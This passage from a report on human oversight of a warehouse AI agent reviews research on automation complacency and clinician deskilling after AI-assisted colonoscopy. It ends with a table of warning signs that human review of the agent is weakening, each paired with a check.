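- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

The first objection is the most convincing. An agent that helps a mechanic find a brake fault may well make him better at dealing with faults, but this does not show how he would manage if the agent gave the wrong diagnosis. The objections weaken the contrary evidence but provide no evidence from real workplaces, where Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open.

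Later evidence has not settled the question. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested people on a simulated air traffic control task. When the automation missed a conflict between aircraft, people using less automation resolved it faster than people using more. This supports the lumberjack effect, though again only in a simulation. Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, reports a meta-analysis in which adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between people and machines as conditions change, reduced workload and moderately improved safety. How a system divides work may therefore matter as well as how much it automates.

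The warehouse can measure the effect on its own staff by timing a recovery drill at the approval stage and repeating it after three months of bounded action. If the supervisor took 10 minutes to find a wrong booking in the first drill and 25 in the second, the company should return more of the planning to her, even if researchers still disagree.

### Loss of skill after routine AI use

The best-known recent evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI for finding growths. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months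 before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

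The study does not prove that AI caused the change. The patients before and after were different people, and there was no comparison centre without AI. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of the searching. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

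If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Inattention might also be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study as reassuring. Together, the two studies justify watching for a loss of skill but not assuming it will happen.

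A warehouse that wants to detect a decline in its mechanics' ability to find worn brakes has to measure that ability before it introduces the agent. Small tests will detect only large losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of worn brakes found, the warehouse would need about 290 test cases before and 290 after. Few sites could manage that, so it makes more sense to keep the mechanics practising without the agent than to wait for proof that they have got worse.

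### Warning signs

Between formal tests, the company can watch its ordinary records for changes. Each sign in the table could have an innocent explanation or a worrying one, so the company should check before anyone blames the overseer.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics approve nearly every proposal | The agent is usually right, or nobody is reading the proposals | Plant errors and count catches and wrong rejections |
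| Review times fall but the approval rate stays the same | Mechanics have learned the routine cases, or have stopped inspecting trucks | Plant an error that only a physical inspection can reveal |
| One shift rejects far fewer proposals than the others | That shift is short of staff, or its bonus rewards released trucks | Compare workloads and pay rules, then review a sample of decisions |
| Supervisors ask for automatic approval | They have too many harmless actions to approve | Count the approvals and remove those that cannot lead to injury |
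| Staff override the agent much more often | The agent has bad data, or staff have lost trust in it | Check the overridden proposals against what the mechanic found |
| An aisle produces no alerts for a week | The aisle is safer, or a camera or connection has failed | Move a dummy past the camera and visit the aisle |
| Stop drills take longer | The supervisor is overloaded, or the software responds more slowly | Time her reaction and the software's response separately |
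| Staff struggle to plan a day without the agent | They have lost practice, or the records are hard to use | Repeat the exercise with better records, then give them regular planning work |
| The agent's behaviour changes overnight | The supplier has updated the model, or a data source has changed | Return the agent to the approval stage and replay the saved test cases |
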